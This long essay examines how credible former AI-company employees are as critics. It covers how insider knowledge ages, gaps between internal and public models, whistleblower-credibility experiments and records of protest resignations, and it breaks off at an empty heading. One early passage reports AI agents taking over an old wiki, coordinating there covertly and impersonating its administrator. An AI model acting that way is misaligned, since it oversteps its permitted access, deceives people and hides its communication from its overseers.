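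Inside knowledge of how a company views its own progress can last about as long as Buck's figure. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. This became public in November, about twelve weeks later, because METR had read the private version.

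According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors. A researcher who had worked with that evidence and then resigned would still know, unlike the public, why the evaluators reached their conclusions, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent the researcher from explaining them.

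Incidents can also stay private for some time. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks, at one point impersonating its administrator. The public learned of this in September 2026, but OpenAI seems to have known for many months, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026).

Knowledge of how colleagues behave under pressure probably lasts longest, as long as those colleagues stay. In 2025, Anthropic gained 22 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, OpenAI gained 5.7 and Meta gained 3, according to figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, published in Fortune (2026). Google DeepMind's ratio had fallen from about 12 to about 2. Most of a former Anthropic researcher's old colleagues are therefore still there, but a growing share of the staff never met the researcher. This matters less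 if the same few leaders make the important decisions.

### What non-compete periods measure

When AI companies pay departing staff not to join a rival, they put a monetary value on what those staff know. In 2025 several outlets reported that Google DeepMind was doing this with some of its British staff. According to Chang and Hsiao of DIGITIMES, these staff were kept on full salary for up to six months, or a year for senior researchers. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that the restriction especially affected people on key projects. According to TechSpot, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that every week someone at DeepMind asked him in despair how to escape. Google said that its contracts met market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its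 legitimate interests, ITC.ua reported.

Six to twelve months is two to five times Buck's figure, but the two don't really conflict, because Google was protecting commercial value. Meta might highly value a recipe for mixing training data that reveals nothing about danger, but have no use for evidence that managers ignored a safety test, which could matter a great deal to a regulator. Many leavers also join rivals. Fortune reported that of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They can take secrets to their new employers without the public ever learning them.

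The length of a non-compete also depends on things other than knowledge. It keeps a skilled person from working for a competitor, which would be worth paying for even if the person had forgotten every secret, and it may discourage others from resigning. The cost of salaries limits the length, as do British courts, which enforce these clauses only if they consider them reasonable, so the period can be shorter than the life of the company's secrets. DeepMind's practice suggests that some technical knowledge keeps its commercial value for at least half a year, but it is very weak evidence of how long a safety warning stays accurate.

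### The widening gap between internal and public models

Buck expected employees' information advantage to shrink at first, as competition forced faster releases, and then perhaps to grow sharply. He worried that AI companies would be most secretive when information mattered most. If AI speeds up a company's research and the company pulls clearly ahead, it has less need to release its best models and more reason to keep them for internal use. Gossip might also stop.

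By November 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's team spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

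The faster the field moves, the further behind a researcher falls after a few months away. At twice the old pace, 2.5 months brings as much progress as five months used to. With METR's low and high figures, those 2.5 months would equal 2.75 or 7.25 months at the old pace.

The finding also tests Buck's view that a well-connected outsider knows enough to make reasonable decisions. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought they had less excuse for being surprised, because insiders had been saying loudly that progress was fast and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. So the outsiders erred partly by giving insiders' public statements too little weight. Secrecy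 also explains some of the error, because only the internal models make the acceleration plain. Mowshowitz accepted that the public models alone could support a story of one sudden jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

Brinton used METR's chart to calculate the gap between Anthropic's best internal and best public models for each day from late February to late September 2026. It averaged about five points on a capability index, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when the company had withdrawn its Fable model. In August, Anthropic described its unreleased Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It said the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a jump that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought was worth several release cycles. Mills reported that by late November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether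 to keep future models internal permanently. Mills's sources also described much stronger internal models, which suggests that the gap grew during the autumn, although anonymous interviews aren't directly comparable with a company's formal report.

The gap between companies' internal and released models could easily grow further. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help the company's own research. Staff have to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model for tasks like making slide presentations. A company racing to build better AI may decide that this isn't worth the delay, or fear that each new release will turn the public or the government against it. Patel therefore expects the gap to grow in months as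 well as in capability. A former employee's knowledge of a hidden model would then stay private for longer, even though the company would replace that model sooner.

Competition still brings information out quickly, which helps former employees keep up. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that in October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, before the public could use it. In August, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release the model broadly, with its strongest cyber abilities limited to trusted testers at first. Outsiders can also learn about an unreleased model from its results. When an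 Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders learned how strong it was at mathematics without being able to use it.

Mandatory reporting helps officials more than the public, because the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August edition raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", so anyone who had left in the spring and was still quoting the old rating was now wrong. Axios reported that Anthropic also admitted to being less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered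 improvements. When tests stop registering improvements, published scores are a poorer substitute for the impressions of people who use a model every day, so employees keep an advantage even over people who read the report.

Patel proposed a stronger rule that could shorten the wait by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Outsiders would then know a lot more about the models that matter most, so losing access to them would matter less for a researcher who resigned. Outsiders still wouldn't learn how the company trained the model or what its managers had argued about.

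### How different kinds of knowledge age

Different parts of what a former employee knows go out of date at different rates, so a listener who applies the ageing formula should choose k separately for each claim. Nobody has measured these rates, so the ranges below are rough judgements based on the examples.

| Kind of knowledge | How long it stays accurate | How long it stays private | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
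| What the newest models can do | Weeks to months | One to ten months in Buck's examples, perhaps longer in future | New models replace old ones, and competition encourages companies to publish results |
| Algorithms and training data | Months to years | Months to years | Useful methods stay in use, but rivals hire leavers or rediscover the ideas |
| Release dates and research plans | Weeks to months | Until the company announces them | A stronger model or a worrying test result can change the schedule |
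| Safety training methods | Months, perhaps longer | Months to years | Companies revise them for new models and publish their aims more readily than the details |
| Gaps in safeguards | Until the company fixes them, which took eleven months in Anthropic's case | Months to more than a year | Outsiders can rarely check, so they depend on the company, an evaluator or a witness |
| How leaders behave under pressure | Probably years, if the same people stay in charge | Not strictly secret, but hard for outsiders to judge | Character changes slowly, though a change of leadership can make the knowledge useless overnight |
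| Commercial incentives | Probably years | Largely public already | Competition and the need for money outlast any one model |
| Past decisions and incidents | Permanently | Until someone discloses them | Later changes at the company can't alter what happened, though the witness's memory fades |

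## Experiments on who is believed and why

A researcher who has just resigned may know as much about the company as anyone still working there, yet not be believed. Psychologists have tested what makes people trust or distrust a witness, but the relevant experiments involve doctors, accountants and fictional scientists rather than AI employees, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

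### What people assume about motives

Observers can't see why someone spoke out, so they guess. Psychologists call this motive attribution. In 2025 a team of German and Dutch psychologists reported three studies of these guesses. They first asked 201 people to explain the behaviour of Stephan, an imaginary employee who learned that colleagues at his insurance company were misleading potential customers about its products. Depending on the version, Stephan either kept quiet or told the company's compliance department, the financial regulator or a national newspaper.

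A wish to help others, which the team called a prosocial motive, appeared in about 52% of the answers. Personal gain (an individualistic motive) appeared in 36%, and a wish to do the right thing whatever the consequences (a deontic motive) in 31%. A wish to harm the company or the people in it (a competitive motive) appeared in only 12%. Some answers included several motives, so the same person could see Stephan as both principled and self-serving. Nobody credited him with a sense of duty when he had kept quiet.

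The team then ran two experiments, with 867 people in total, on how such guesses affect a whistleblower's reputation. Participants imagined being doctors in a hospital where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, billed an insurer for more treatment than patients had received. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, found out and responded in one of four ways. Participants rated Dr Bauer's moral character from 1 to 6.

| What Dr Bauer did | Average rating, 125 participants | Average rating, 742 participants |
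|---|---|---|
| Told the hospital's compliance department | 4.34 | 4.07 |
| Told the authorities | 4.05 | 3.87 |
| Told a national newspaper | 3.38 | 2.83 |
| Kept quiet | 2.70 | 2.64 |

In the larger experiment, Dr Bauer scored only 0.2 points lower for going to the authorities instead of the compliance department, but another full point lower for going to the newspaper. The gap between the authorities and the newspaper is about 1.1 in Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The Dr Bauer who talked to the press scored below the middle of the scale in both experiments, and in the larger one scored barely higher than the Dr Bauer who did nothing. People seem to have objected much more to the publicity than to involving outsiders.

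Differences in the motives people guessed statistically accounted for about three quarters of the gap between the authorities and the newspaper. Doubts that Dr Bauer was acting out of duty accounted for roughly 40% of the whole gap, a suspected wish to do harm for about 20%, and a weaker impression of wanting to help for about 10%. Suspected self-interest made almost no difference once the analysis included the other motives. If this carries over to AI, looking vengeful would hurt a researcher more than looking ambitious.

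On average, the three ways of speaking up earned Dr Bauer almost a point more than keeping quiet, although going to the newspaper earned only about 0.2 more. The impression that Dr Bauer acted out of duty again mattered most, accounting for roughly 70% of the average gain. Speaking up also made people slightly more suspicious that Dr Bauer wanted to hurt someone, which reduced the gain a little. The four motives together explained only part of the gain.

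The figures for motives are less solid than the ratings. The team randomly varied what Dr Bauer did but only measured participants' guesses about motives, so some participants may have disliked Dr Bauer first and thought of a bad motive afterwards. Saying someone "wanted to do the right thing" is also very close to saying they have good character, and the two answers were strongly correlated (0.78).

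Participants were judging a member of their own team, and earlier research had found that people judge whistleblowers from their own group more harshly than those from other groups. The public may therefore judge a researcher less harshly than former colleagues do. As far as participants knew, Dr Bauer went straight to the newspaper. Real whistleblowers often try internal channels first, as all six people in AIWI's collection did. A critic who can prove they did so might avoid some of the penalty, though the experiments didn't test this.

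The hospital differs from an AI company in a more basic way, because participants knew from the scenario that the overbilling had happened. They judged whether Dr Bauer was a good person, not whether the accusation was true. When a researcher warns that a company could lose control of its models, the main question is whether to believe the warning, and people can think poorly of the researcher and still believe it.

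### "Disgruntled" and "out of date"

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020) divides credibility into trustworthiness and expertise, while Richardson and Garner (2022), in *Stakeholders' Attributions of Whistleblowers*, measured goodwill, trustworthiness and competence. Calling a former employee disgruntled attacks their motives, so it mostly threatens their perceived goodwill and trustworthiness. The charge that they are out of date threatens their perceived competence, in the narrow sense that an honest and able person may no longer be in a position to know.

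Richardson and Garner described whistleblowers to university alumni and to members of fraternities and sororities. The whistleblowers had either altruistic or selfish motives, and had either taken part in the wrongdoing or not. Both groups found complicit whistleblowers less likeable and less credible than innocent ones, according to a summary by the University of North Texas. Selfish motives reduced credibility only among the fraternity and sorority members. How much an accusation of bad motives damages a whistleblower may therefore depend a lot on the audience.

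The result on complicity is awkward for AI researchers such as Coxon, because the people who know most about a dangerous model have often helped build it. But listeners who don't think building AI models is wrong in itself may not hold this against a critic, and may even take it as proof that the critic knows the subject.

Unlike the two studies above, *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an attack on the speaker makes people stop believing the claim. The team gave 439 American students a series of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. In one, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. After some of the claims, an extra sentence attacked the research, the researcher or both. The students rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point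 scale, and the team compared ratings of the same claims with and without an attack.

| What the extra sentence alleged | Average fall in support, in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher made up data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| The researcher made up data for this claim | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.41 |
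| Colleagues considered the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.05 |

A conflict of interest hurt a claim about as much as a flaw in the study, although Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the evidence to do more damage than purely personal ones. The difference between a conflict of interest and fraud was not statistically significant. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect.

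The results may not mean that a company would do better to call its critic disgruntled than out of date, because the attacks in the experiment don't match those two words very well. Dr Martinez had a conflict of interest because he had been a paid consultant for the foot powder's maker for more than eight years, and he had praised its product. His position is closer to that of a current employee with shares who says the company's models are safe. Someone who has given up their shares avoids that suspicion, although a grudge is also a reason to exaggerate.

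Calling a critic "out of date" implies that the evidence no longer supports the conclusion. That is closer to pointing out that a study had no control group, which did reduce belief, than to accusing someone of bad training or carelessness. So a company that can show what it has changed since the critic left might damage the critic's credibility as much as one that questions the critic's motives, and it would also give the public something useful.

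Some of the attacks also seemed better supported than others. Students read that an ethics committee had established the fraud, but that the charge of sloppiness was just the opinion of other researchers in the field. A specific, well-supported attack on competence might work better.

The team chose invented or obscure topics so that the students would have no firm opinions about them, which probably made the attacks more powerful. An earlier meta-analysis cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* put the effect of a credible source on attitudes at 0.35 to 0.42 immediately after people received a message. The effect varied with how much people already knew, how strong their existing views were and how much time had passed. Many people already have strong opinions about AI companies. Someone who thinks the companies are reckless is unlikely to change their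 mind because a critic has a grudge, and someone who thinks the danger is science fiction probably didn't believe the critic anyway.

### Employees who don't give their names

A current employee can avoid personal attacks by speaking anonymously. Whistleblowing researchers had long assumed that anonymity also makes a report less credible. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) was among the first studies to test this assumption.

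In a doctoral dissertation on the same question, *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, Young (2015) asked compliance and accounting professionals to act as outside consultants to Vitrum Technologies, an invented maker of coated glass. They received the company's accounts and an organisation chart, then read messages between an investigator and an employee who reported financial wrongdoing. The employee was either named or anonymous, and the correspondence had five versions, which differed in how many messages the employee sent and how much information they contained. The participants judged how credible the employee was and how much to spend on an investigation.

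Young and colleagues found that an anonymous employee was less credible than a named one when no conversation followed the report. When the employee and the investigator could write back and forth, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though the experiment may have missed a small one. The investigators also allocated similar amounts of resources to anonymous and named reports, so doubting a source didn't stop them from looking into the matter.

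This suggests that the credibility of unnamed AI company employees depends heavily on who they talk to. A journalist, regulator or outside evaluator can ask follow-up questions, request documents and notice contradictions, so they may come to trust an anonymous source almost as much as a named one. Newspaper readers can't do any of this. The people who told Mills about dangerous internal models answered a reporter's questions, but the public had to rely on the reporter's judgement. An unnamed employee may therefore be most persuasive when someone with a good reputation questions them and publicly vouches for what they said.

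Anonymous reporting lines would also work better if investigators could use them to ask questions. The monthly updates that SB 53 requires may reassure the person who filed a report, but they don't by themselves help the company judge whether the report is true.

Anonymous speakers may lack credibility even when they can converse with their audience. *The impact of anonymity on perceptions of source credibility* (2007) studied anonymous group discussions in electronic meeting systems and found evidence that anonymity undermined members' credibility and influence. People in a meeting may care more about who is speaking than an investigator does, because it is the investigator's job to follow up reports.

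Anonymity can also distract people from the warning. In September 2018 The New York Times published an anonymous editorial by an official in the Trump administration who claimed to be part of a resistance inside it. Richardson studied the public response with Craig Scott of the University of Texas at Austin. According to the University of North Texas, they found a tension between protecting the writer and establishing the writer's credibility, and another between discussing the message and discussing who sent it. This was a case study, so it can't show how much less people believed the editorial because it was anonymous. But an anonymous warning from inside an AI company could easily lead people to speculate about who wrote it, and the company's security team would try to identify the writer too.

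### Whether a rebuttal fades

When a company attacks a critic's character, listeners may remember the critic's warning longer than the attack. Psychologists first noticed this pattern, called the sleeper effect, during the Second World War, when they showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was bigger after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers first thought the soldiers had forgotten where the message came from. Later experiments showed that people could often remember an untrustworthy source, and suggested that they had stopped connecting it with the message.

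*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets on the sleeper effect, in which a distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time. On average, there was no sleeper effect in the strict sense. People given a reason to distrust a message became more persuaded by 0.08 standard deviations, but people who had never received the message shifted by the same amount. Over similar periods, people who had received a message from a credible source became less persuaded, by 0.21 standard deviations. The advantage of being trusted therefore shrank mainly because trusted messages became less persuasive. A researcher whom everyone believes on the day of the resignation can expect some of that belief to fade, even if nobody answers the accusation.

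The effect was larger, with persuasion rising by about 0.25, when the reason for distrust came after the message and the audience was able and motivated to think about what it had heard. The reason had to be strong enough to cancel most of the message's effect at first, since otherwise there was little to recover. The effect was also larger in experiments where fewer people remembered the reason for distrust.

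Persuasion rose by 0.22 when experimenters added a disclaimer, such as a note that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when they attributed the message to an untrustworthy source. Part of this difference comes from timing, because the disclaimers always followed the message, while many experiments named the source beforehand. When people learned about the untrustworthy source afterwards, persuasion rose by 0.09, which is too small to distinguish confidently from zero.

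A company's rebuttal usually follows the warning, so its effect could fade for people who had already read the warning carefully. The effect of a flat denial, which resembles a disclaimer, would probably fade more than that of doubts about the critic's motives. But many people will first hear of the warning from an article about the critic's supposed grudge, which gives them a reason for distrust before they learn what the warning says. A journalist who introduces the critic as "a disgruntled former employee" does the same. In experiments with that order, there was no sleeper effect.

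*The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) suggests why order matters. If people know from the start that a source is unreliable, this shapes how they picture events, but if they learn it later, they store it as a separate memory, which they can stop connecting with the story. The researchers expected this to happen within 45 minutes.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) reports that labelling false news stories on social media as disputed helped only briefly before partisan bias returned. To help explain the sleeper effect, it gives the example of someone who sees a labelled story and then receives the same story from a friend without the label. A video of a researcher's warning can likewise circulate for years without the company's reply. If partisanship works here as it did with false news, the reply's effect would fade fastest among people already inclined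 to believe the warning.

A real company can also do things that the experimenters mostly didn't. It can repeat its rebuttal whenever the critic appears, which should keep people connecting the two. It can give a substantial answer, such as a description of a new monitoring system, which people may remember as an argument in its own right. Most of the experiments used students, and a typical group had only 27 people. The two measurements were usually a little over two weeks apart, so the experiments are weak evidence about a dispute that lasts for years.

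If the sleeper effect does occur outside the laboratory, its consequences depend on what people forget. They will judge a warning more accurately if they forget an unfair remark about the critic's grudge, but less accurately if they forget that the critic left two years ago. The critic's knowledge becomes more outdated every month, so the effect could lead people to give old testimony more weight over time when they should give it less.

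### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments varied whether the speaker still worked for the organisation, or how long ago they had left, so any claim that the public believes current employees more than former ones, or the reverse, is a guess. The most common definition of whistleblowing includes both groups. It covers disclosures by "organization members (former or current)", as Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) note in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, a review of research methods in the field.

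Resigning could make a critic either less or more credible. A former employee is easier to dismiss as bitter or out of date, but people may think a current employee who goes to the press is betraying colleagues while still taking the company's salary. Nobody has measured which impression is stronger.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give all participants the same warning about an AI company, but tell some that its author still works there, others that the author left last week, and others that the author left two years ago. Some participants would also read a reply from the company calling the author disgruntled, some would read one calling the author out of date, and the rest would read no reply. The researchers would ask how likely the warning was to be true, then ask again a month later. They would need to vary the age of the evidence separately from the date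 of departure, because someone who left two years ago may be describing something a colleague saw last week.

Military officers would make a useful comparison, since serving and retired officers often comment on the same wars. The match with AI would be loose, though, because most retired officers left at the end of a normal career and are less likely to seem bitter than someone who resigned in protest. Serving officers also have much less freedom to criticise their superiors.

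Even a well-designed test would probably have to use an invented company. Fischer and Gollwitzer point out that real whistleblowing is hard to study because it is rare and confidential, and the people and organisations involved may not want to tell scientists about it. Scenarios are quick and cheap to run, but people's answers about an imaginary situation can differ from what they do in a real one. For example, the factors that predict whether people intend to report wrongdoing don't always predict whether they actually report it. Believing a warning may be similar, because a participant risks nothing by rating a researcher as credible, while a legislator who acts on the researcher's word could lose an election.

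## Records of whistleblowers and protest resignations

In real cases, unlike in experiments, whistleblowers risk their careers and the people they tell have a decision to make. But researchers can usually collect only the cases that became public.

Beri and Baker (2026) assembled such a collection in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help governments design a whistleblower programme for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. They researched each case using interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The figures are ranges or minimums where the sources were incomplete.

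### Most spoke before they left

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they accused. At least 77% made their first report while they still worked there, and at least 67% did so within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside. By the last report, at least 83% of the whistleblowers had gone to someone outside.

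Of the 30 whistleblowers, 57–67% faced retaliation, most often harassment. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%, and four whistleblowers received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%.

If an employee reports a problem in March and loses the job in June, a dated copy of the complaint would prove that it came first. Without one, the employee may look, a year later, just like someone who left angry and then made an accusation.

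Beri and Baker judged that at least 10 of the 30 whistleblowers had a grudge and at least 26 had a moral motive, so at least six had both. Laboratory participants think worse of a whistleblower who seems to want to hurt someone, but people with grudges in this sample made accusations that had an effect on real wrongdoing, so a grudge does not show that a claim is false.

But the sample can't show how much a grudge should count against a critic, because that also depends on how common grudges are among people who make false accusations, and lists of notable whistleblowers leave out failed accusations. The motives are also partly guesswork, since whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled. The researchers compared several accounts of each case but could not tell whether the whistleblower had a grudge in nine of the cases.

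### What famous cases leave out

The sample contains only whistleblowers who succeeded and became well known, so we can't conclude from these figures that people who speak while employed do better than people who leave first. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem, which is called selection bias because the way a case gets into the sample is related to the result being studied.

A list of successful whistleblowers can mislead badly because it doesn't show how many people tried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a list contains 20 people who spoke as employees and five who spoke after leaving. If 2,000 employees and 50 former employees had tried, their success rates were 1% and 10%, so leaving first worked much better. The list would be the same if 200 employees and 500 former employees had tried, but the rates would then be 10% and 1%.

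The fame of these cases distorts other figures too. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, probably because a story with a named hero gets more attention. Cases in which a manager listened and quietly fixed the problem are probably missing, as they are from AIWI's collection of AI insiders. Former employees whom nobody believed are probably missing too.

The US State Department has a more complete count of internal dissent. During the Vietnam War it set up a Dissent Channel, through which diplomats can object to a policy and expect a written reply. Harry Kopp, a former department official, noted that diplomats had sent about ten messages a year on average and that only a handful had affected policy. Hall Hall (2021), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, reported his figures alongside interviews with officials who had to choose whether to stay or leave. She herself resigned from the British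 embassy in Washington in 2019 because she felt she was being told to give Americans half-truths about Brexit.

That is a poor success rate, but changing a foreign policy is harder than getting an employer to stop a fraud, because leaders have often heard the arguments already. In 1993, Eric Rubin and 12 colleagues signed a dissent message about Bosnia. The Secretary of State met them, listened, and said he had known their arguments and decided otherwise.

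Four diplomats in their thirties instead resigned publicly over Bosnia, and the first resignation shocked Washington, according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017). Rubin told Hall Hall that resignations rarely change policy, and that someone who resigns may be a "One Day Wonder" who gets a few days of news coverage and perhaps an invitation to speak at a think tank. Rubin himself stayed and became an ambassador, so he is not a neutral judge. Nobody has a count of resignations and their effects to compare with Kopp's count of messages.

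### Passing on what colleagues say

Company hotlines provide a much larger record, which includes reports that came to nothing. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than two million reports made to over 1,000 publicly traded US companies between 2004 and 2017. NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for employers, gave them access. They compared first-hand reports with second-hand ones, in which the person reporting had heard about the problem from someone else.

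*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reported that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. If managers substantiated 30% of first-hand reports, for example, they would substantiate about 44% of second-hand ones. Companies that received more second-hand reports also tended to have fewer lawsuits and government fines.

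Part of the explanation is that people complain about small wrongs done to themselves but rarely report small wrongs done to others. An employee might tell the hotline that a colleague moved his stapler, but probably wouldn't report the theft of someone else's. People with first-hand knowledge of something serious may also keep quiet because they took part in it. Second-hand reports are also more often about accounting or business integrity than first-hand ones, according to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019). The comparison therefore doesn't show that repeating a story makes it more accurate.

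The 47.7% figure may not show that second-hand reports are more often true, because managers decided which ones to confirm. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) added experiments to the hotline data and found that managers suspected self-interest in first-hand reports but assumed that people pass on others' concerns only when they are legitimate. Some of the 47.7% could therefore reflect managers' assumptions. The lower number of lawsuits suggests that the reports also contained useful information, although well-run companies might have both more helpful employees and fewer legal problems.

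A researcher who has left an AI company increasingly depends on second-hand knowledge. If she says three people still on her old team told her about skipped safety tests, the hotline results are a reason not to dismiss this as gossip. However, a manager who receives such a report can question the witnesses and check the test records, but the public can't. Managers also trust second-hand reports because the person making them seems to have nothing at stake. Someone who resigned over safety has a stake in showing that the company is unsafe, and may repeat worrying stories and forget reassuring ones.

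### Officials who resigned in protest

*Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, compared American and British officials who left government in the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official's public criticism was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" and came between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976) gives their main results in *Book Review*.

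| | Share of all resignations | Later regained an equal or higher post |
|---|---|---|
| American officials who protested | 8.7% | 3% |
| American officials who left quietly | 91.3% | 20% |
| British officials who protested | 53.8% | 45.2% |
| British officials who left quietly | 46.2% | 41.7% |

Only 11.8% of the American protesters returned to government in any post, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. The smallest numbers that fit the American percentages are 34 protesters among about 390 resignations, in which case the 3% would be one person. Even so, the difference between one in 34 and one in five is unlikely to be due to chance. The British percentages fit 42 protesters among 78 resignations, too few to conclude much from the small difference between the two British groups.

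Weisband and Franck concluded that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward" for such independence. Davis (2017) quoted this line in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* when he advised American officials to leave quietly. Shapiro thought the statistics could not support firm conclusions. Protesters might not have returned because the administration changed, or because they were too disillusioned to want another post. Quiet leavers might have been more open-minded, and so easier for later presidents to work with. Shapiro also considered the British comparison almost meaningless, because a British minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament and has a recognised role as a critic. Even the quiet leavers did better in Britain than in America.

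None of these percentages measures whether people believed the protesters. A president might refuse to rehire a critic because the public found the criticism convincing. If American officials really did lose their careers by protesting, their protests should also have been a stronger signal than British ones, because the officials sacrificed more.

The prospect of returning can also keep a former insider quiet. Jill Rutter, who resigned as the British finance minister's press secretary in 1997, told Hall Hall that she had declined to testify to a parliamentary committee because she thought she might want to go back into government. When Anthony Eden resigned as Foreign Secretary, he condemned the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, but kept silent about what had triggered his resignation, Chamberlain's rejection of a secret diplomatic initiative by President Roosevelt. An AI researcher who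 hopes to work in the industry again has a similar reason to keep the most damaging evidence private.

Shapiro also doubted that protesters give the public a reliable account, because they want to justify themselves. Elliot Richardson became famous for resigning as attorney general during the Watergate scandal when President Nixon wanted him to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor. Few people knew that Richardson had spent the previous week helping the White House try to limit Cox's investigation. Shapiro added that a president sometimes can't answer a critic fully without revealing secrets, and so attacks the critic instead. AI companies with trade secrets to protect can face the same choice, so a personal attack doesn't prove that the company has no better answer.

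Protest resignations have become easier to find since 1975. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) counts more than 100 officials who resigned on principle during the first Trump administration, many of whom explained why in public letters or newspaper articles. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, counts 72 officials who publicly resigned in protest in the first eight months of the second administration. These counts include staff more junior than those Weisband and Franck studied and don't give the total number of resignations, so they can't show how far the 8.7% has risen.

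Many of the recent protesters acted together. CREW describes 21 employees of the US Digital Service who resigned on the same day with a joint letter. Clark thought joint action was most powerful when senior officials threatened to resign together to prevent an abuse, which lets them use their bargaining power before they give it up. Joint action may also make protesters more credible. Hall Hall observed that critics often call officials who resign "no-hopers" whose careers were going nowhere. That is harder to say of 21 people at once. Still, colleagues who resign together may have persuaded one another, so their signatures aren't fully independent evidence.

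### Company directors who criticised on the way out

Records of company directors allow researchers to compare public criticism with financial results. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) studied 52 publicly announced resignations by outside directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it. They compared these with 52 randomly chosen companies where an outside director had left without an announcement in the financial press. About half of the directors who announced their resignations said they were busy, and the other half criticised the company.

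Directors who criticized their companies when they resigned had usually left troubled ones, where sales and operating performance had recently fallen, the boards were weak, and the accounts contained signs that managers had inflated earnings. Companies whose directors said they were leaving because they were too busy had also performed somewhat poorly, but their accounts contained no such signs. In the six months after the criticism, the criticized companies changed managers more often and their shares did better than the market.

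The directors who voiced criticism seem to have acted partly out of self-interest, since many were finance professionals who had served on audit or pay committees and wanted to protect their reputations. Their criticism was still informative. These cases are better evidence than a list of famous whistleblowers, because the researchers didn't choose directors for having been right. But the sample includes only about 26 critics, and struggling companies often replace managers whether or not anyone resigns. An AI researcher's warning about a future model is also much harder to check than a complaint about last year's accounts.

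### Time since departure

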